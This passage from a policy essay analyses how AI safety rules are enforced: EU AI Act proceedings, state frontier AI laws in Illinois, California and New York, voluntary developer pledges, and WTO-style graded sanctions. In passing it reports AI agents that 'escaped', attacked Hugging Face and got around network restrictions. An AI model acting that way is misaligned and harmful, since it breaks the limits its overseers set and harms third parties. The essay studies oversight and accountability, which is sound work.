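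Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the Commission plans to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Even a formal case might not lead to a fine. The act exempts some research, and the duties on the riskiest models begin when a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web notes in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was internal and had never been released. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If that argument fails, a developer could cause serious harm with an unreleased model without breaking the rules meant to control such risks.

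The Commission's power to evaluate models could make it less dependent on developers. The implementing regulation allows it to request the same access that a provider's employees have, including to source code and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The Commission can also have the provider switch off logging of the evaluation, so that the provider cannot easily learn what is being tested. To check that outside experts are independent, it must consider their business ties with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

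The Commission also has to be willing to accept the political consequences of enforcement. Bloomberg notes that the investigations could increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of targeting American firms. A developer that expects its government to intervene has less reason to fear the maximum penalty.

### American state laws

Illinois has gone further than the other two states in checking what developers tell it. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law firm Cooley describes this requirement in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious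 injury. The duty to assess internal use covers a type of risk that the EU's rules may miss.

From 2028, companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, find no such requirement in California or New York. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act also bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

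The penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. In Illinois and New York, a first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour. A state could increase the total by treating each missed report as a separate violation, but a large developer might still decide that breaking the law is worth the penalty.

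California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and ties the amount to the violation's severity. It has no separate penalty level for repeat offenders and no cure period, in which a developer could correct a violation without paying a penalty.

One smaller penalty in Illinois does stop when the developer complies. Failing to file a statement of ownership and contacts costs $1,000 a day, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. A full year's delay would cost only $365,000, so the penalty is a weak deterrent.

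Small penalties might still help, as they did in the commons Ostrom studied, if the rules expose violations. Customers, investors and other regulators could learn about a developer's violations from an audit under the Illinois act, and their reactions could harm the developer much more than the fine. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, and people harmed by a violation cannot sue under it.

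Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must identify federal requirements on incident reporting, risk reduction and audits that are at least as strict as its own. Developers could then satisfy the corresponding state duties by complying with those federal requirements.

### Promises that developers can change

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A company that breaks it faces criticism and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty under the accord.

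Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Such evaluators could speed up detection, but neither promise carries a penalty, and a company could withdraw the evaluators' access when they were about to find something damaging. A contract that required the company to announce any loss of access would at least make the withdrawal public. Anthropic had already promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give government testers early access to its most advanced models, but that commitment is also voluntary.

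Anthropic faced no formal sanction when it changed its safety policy, because the policy was its own. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition fits a stag hunt, because it makes Anthropic's caution depend on its rivals.

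State law makes some of these promises enforceable. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for not following it. Illinois also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, with an exception for statements made in good faith. But a developer can weaken a commitment it finds inconvenient without penalty, as long as it publishes the change and the revised framework meets the legal minimum.

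OpenAI imposed its 2026 training pauses on itself, so they were not sanctions either. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Both pauses were costly and temporary, like a time-limited sanction. But OpenAI could also decide when to end them, so they give other companies little reason to expect punishment for a similar failure.

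### Proposals for international enforcement

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other civil society groups call for the Commission to use its full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations. They support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The Commission is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

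Inspectors could use computing power to check compliance with an agreement on large training runs. They could compare records of chip sales with the chips installed in data centres, and electricity use with the work that a company reports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes tamper-resistant hardware inside the chips that could monitor their use and block a run that broke the agreed limits. These methods would miss chips that inspectors did not know about. They also could not show whether a company had carried out its safety tests honestly. To check that, inspectors would need access to the model and the people working on it.

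International graded sanctions also need a way to decide how large a response should be and when it must stop, which trade law has had since 1995.

### Temporary retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) relies on governments to bring complaints when they think another government has broken the trade rules, and a panel decides each case. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the losing government gets a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it does not comply and the two governments cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

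The retaliation has to be equivalent to the trade harm, and arbitrators set the amount if the governments disagree. It must also be temporary, ending once the losing government removes the measure that broke the rules or the two governments settle, so the losing government knows in advance how to end it.

A dispute over American tax breaks for exporters shows how graded sanctions can work. In 2002, arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate by up to about $4 billion a year. The EU began in March 2004 with an extra tariff of 5% on selected goods and raised it by one percentage point a month, up to a planned maximum of 17%. Congress voted to repeal the tax breaks that October, and the EU suspended the tariffs in January 2005, when they had reached 14%. The repeal let some companies keep their benefits, so the EU prepared to bring the tariffs back, and Congress removed those benefits in May 2006.

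The timing suggests that the rising tariffs helped, but they were not the only cause. Congress had been working on a repeal before the tariffs began, and the new law gave manufacturers other tax cuts that made the repeal easier to accept.

Retaliation has been less successful in other trade disputes. From 1999 the United States imposed tariffs worth $116.8 million a year over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU kept the ban, and the tariffs ended in 2011 after it agreed to import more hormone-free beef. Antigua and Barbuda won the right to impose $21 million a year in retaliation for American restrictions on online gambling. But taxing American imports would have hurt its small economy more than it hurt the United States, which kept the restrictions.

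These cases probably make the system look weaker than it is. Governments have filed more than 600 complaints since 1995, and few have reached the retaliation stage. Many losing governments change their rules before then, some perhaps because they expect retaliation, so the disputes that get that far tend to be the hardest to resolve. The system has also become less reliable since December 2019, when its appeals body lost the quorum it needed to hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments. A losing government could then keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that could not decide the case.

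Requiring retaliation to be equivalent to the harm limits what it can deter. Suppose a measure gains one country 1 unit a year and costs another the same, and retaliation begins after three years. Retaliation worth 1 unit a year then cancels any further gain, so the country has no reason to continue the measure. But it keeps the 3 units it has already gained, so it would have done worse by obeying the rules from the start. In the dispute over export tax breaks, more than six years passed between the EU's complaint and its first tariffs.

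An agreement between AI developers could copy the WTO's independent arbitration and its rule for ending retaliation, but it would have to charge an offender for the whole period since the breach began. Even that charge could come too late if the offender had already won a lasting lead, so the agreement would also need interim measures like the Commission's, which would let an enforcer stop a suspected violation while investigating it.
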